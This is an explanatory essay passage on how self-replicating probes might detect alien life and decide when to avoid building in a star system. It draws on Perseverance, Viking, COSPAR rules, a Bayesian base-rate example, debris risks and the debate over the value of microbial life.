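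Examining a world up close may not settle whether it has life. In 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover examined a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls, which has pale spots with dark rims. In 2025, Joel Hurowitz and colleagues reported that the rock contains organic carbon and that the spots seem to contain an iron phosphate and an iron sulphide. On Earth, microbes often leave these minerals behind when they feed on organic matter in mud. Chemical reactions can also make them without life, though for the sulphide this usually requires heat. The rock shows little sign of having been hot, but slower reactions in cold mud remain possible. The team calls the spots a potential biosignature and has not estimated the probability that life made them.

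Scientists dispute whether the K2-18 b signal exists. They agree that the spots at Cheyava Falls are real but not on what made them, and more pictures of the same kind would not settle it. The rover drilled a sample, but it is still on Mars, and the laboratories that could test it properly are on Earth. A probe with a factory could build its own laboratory, which would help, but the Viking landers carried laboratories to Mars and their results were disputed too. Martian soil gave off gas when the landers fed it nutrients, as soil with microbes would, but another instrument found no convincing trace of organic matter. Most scientists now attribute the gas to reactive chemicals in the soil.

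### If life is rare

Suppose one system in 1,000 has life, and a probe's test detects it 90 per cent of the time but also gives a positive result in 5 per cent of lifeless systems. The table shows the results for a million systems.

| | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 systems with life | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 systems without life | 49,950 | 949,050 |

The chance of life is only 1.8 per cent (900 in 50,850) after a positive result and about 0.01 per cent after a negative one.

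The more harm the probe would do by building in a living system, the surer it must be that the system has no life. The limit from the occupancy check, 1 / (1 + L), applies here too, with L now standing for that harm. If L is 20, the limit is 4.8 per cent, and the probe should build even after a positive result. If L is 1,000, it should build only after a negative result. If L is 100,000, it should not build after either result without a better test.

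Repeating the test helps only if the errors are independent. If they are, a second positive result raises the chance of life to 24 per cent and a third to 85 per cent. But suppose that 1 per cent of lifeless systems have minerals or gases that always pass for life. Those 9,990 systems will test positive every time, along with at most 1,000 living ones, so the chance of life cannot rise above 9 per cent. Harrison and North's point about microbes on one planet also applies here, because repeating a test on one planet means testing the same chemistry again.

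Probes do not have to be certain that a system has life to leave it alone. If they skipped every system with a positive result, the lineage would give up about 5 per cent of all systems, nearly all of them lifeless. At ten launches per site, that would barely slow the expansion. The 100 living systems that tested negative are a bigger worry, because probes would build in every one.

### Buried and dormant life

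Some life would be very hard to detect from a distance. Jupiter's moon Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus have oceans beneath their ice, and anything living there might leave no trace on the surface. Microbes can also lie dormant, and COSPAR counts dormant organisms as living. A probe that looked only for activity, such as changes in gases, could miss them.

To protect hidden oceans, COSPAR treats every icy world as needing protection unless a mission team can show that the chance of any part of the spacecraft reaching ice or water warmer than -28°C within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. A probe could follow the same rule by checking whether a world has anywhere that life could be, which is much easier to measure than whether life is there.

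That would put a lot of territory off limits. COSPAR lists 27 known or suspected icy worlds in the Solar System, from Ceres in the asteroid belt to Sedna far beyond Neptune. They include many of the most convenient places for a factory, and Barlow suggests building on the moons of an outer planet. A factory's heat would also be a danger there. If all 7 megawatts from one of Ellery's factory modules went into the ice beneath it, the heat would melt more than 300,000 tonnes a year, and a large factory could sink towards the ocean. COSPAR lets mission teams ignore brief warming from a landing if it opens no path to warmer layers below, but a factory would heat the ice for centuries.

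Small asteroids and most comets would still be available. COSPAR thinks they seldom need protection from contamination, and they contain far more material than Barlow's plan requires.

### How much of the system to leave alone

If a probe finds life on a planet, it could protect the place where the life is, the whole planet, the planet and its moons, or the entire system. Protecting only the place where the life is would be closest to COSPAR's special regions, but it is risky on a planet with an atmosphere. Sagan and colleagues warned that Martian dust storms could carry microbes around the planet, with dust grains shielding them from ultraviolet light that would otherwise kill them. A buffer a few hundred kilometres wide would not stop that, so the whole planet is a more sensible minimum.

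Protecting a living world may also mean protecting its moons. Earth's Moon raises most of the tides and steadies the tilt of Earth's axis, which helps to keep the climate stable. A quota of 1 per cent of the Solar System's solid material, even excluding the Oort cloud, would be enough to remove the whole Moon. A probe could therefore do great harm to life on Earth without exceeding its quota or touching the planet.

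Mining farther away is less dangerous but not harmless. The asteroid belt has so little mass that removing it would hardly change the planets' orbits. Debris is a greater concern. Breaking a 10-kilometre asteroid into pieces 100 metres across would produce a million of them. If one in 10,000 eventually hit the living planet, that would be 100 impacts, each with the energy of a large nuclear bomb. Careful miners might instead make the planet safer by using up asteroids that were going to hit it, although a probe would have to track asteroid orbits for a long time to identify them.

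Exempting the entire system avoids all these calculations, and it puts few systems off limits if life is rare. If life is common, a narrower zone would work better. The probe could stay away from the living planet, its moons and any other body that might have life, and mine only small bodies whose orbits keep them and their debris far from those places. It should also approach the system on a path that misses the living planet. Viking's engineers similarly aimed their rocket's upper stage to miss Mars, and a ten-million-tonne probe that failed to brake would do far more damage than an empty rocket.

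### What microbes are worth

The size of L, the harm done by building on a living world, is an ethical question, and it is hardest to answer when the life is microbial. COSPAR's stated aims are to protect scientific research and Earth. Harrison and North mention that many experts at the time also felt that contaminating a planet was simply wrong, and that some worried Earth microbes might hinder later settlers.

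If microbes matter only to science, their protection can end when the research does. COSPAR's periods of 50 and 1,000 years fit this view. A probe could study the microbes, store samples, send home their genetic sequences or the equivalent, and then start mining. But nobody can tell when the research is finished. Biologists are still discovering basic facts about microbes on Earth after more than three centuries of study.

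Others think microbes have value in themselves. The biologist Charles Cockell has defended a version of this view, and Sagan wrote that if Mars has life, even if only microbes, people should leave the planet to it. The planetary scientist Christopher McKay goes further and suggests helping Martian life to flourish if it arose separately from life on Earth. Robert Zubrin, who campaigns for settling Mars, replies that people kill microbes all the time without thinking about it.

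Zubrin has a good argument against valuing each individual microbe, since on that view sterilizing the Viking landers with heat would have been a massacre. But his argument does not count against valuing a whole form of life that exists nowhere else. People who use antibiotics without hesitation might still object to wiping out the only life that began independently of our own. This is a reason to protect a living world, though not every patch of it, and it is weaker if probes find that the same microbes have spread to thousands of planets.

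A blanket exemption has drawbacks even if microbes have value. It stops only the lineage that obeys it, so the next lineage to arrive may strip the system anyway. A small station that watched the planet and warned others off might protect it better than leaving the system empty, which favours Barlow's first option, provided that the factory stays well away from the planet. A rival could also exploit the exemption by scattering hardy microbes on worlds it wanted to reserve. This would take far fewer resources than settling them, and unlike a forged claim marker, the life would be real. The probe could compare the microbes with those it had found elsewhere, but if they were unfamiliar, it could not easily tell whether they were native.

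The makers have to settle these questions before launch, because a distant probe may wait thousands of years for advice. Cooper (2014), in *The Interstellar Ethics of Self-Replicating Probes*, argues that people who send such probes must take responsibility for what the probes do. A sensible default would be to leave any suspected life alone until an answer comes from home. If there is no life there, the lineage loses the use of one system only until it receives permission to build.
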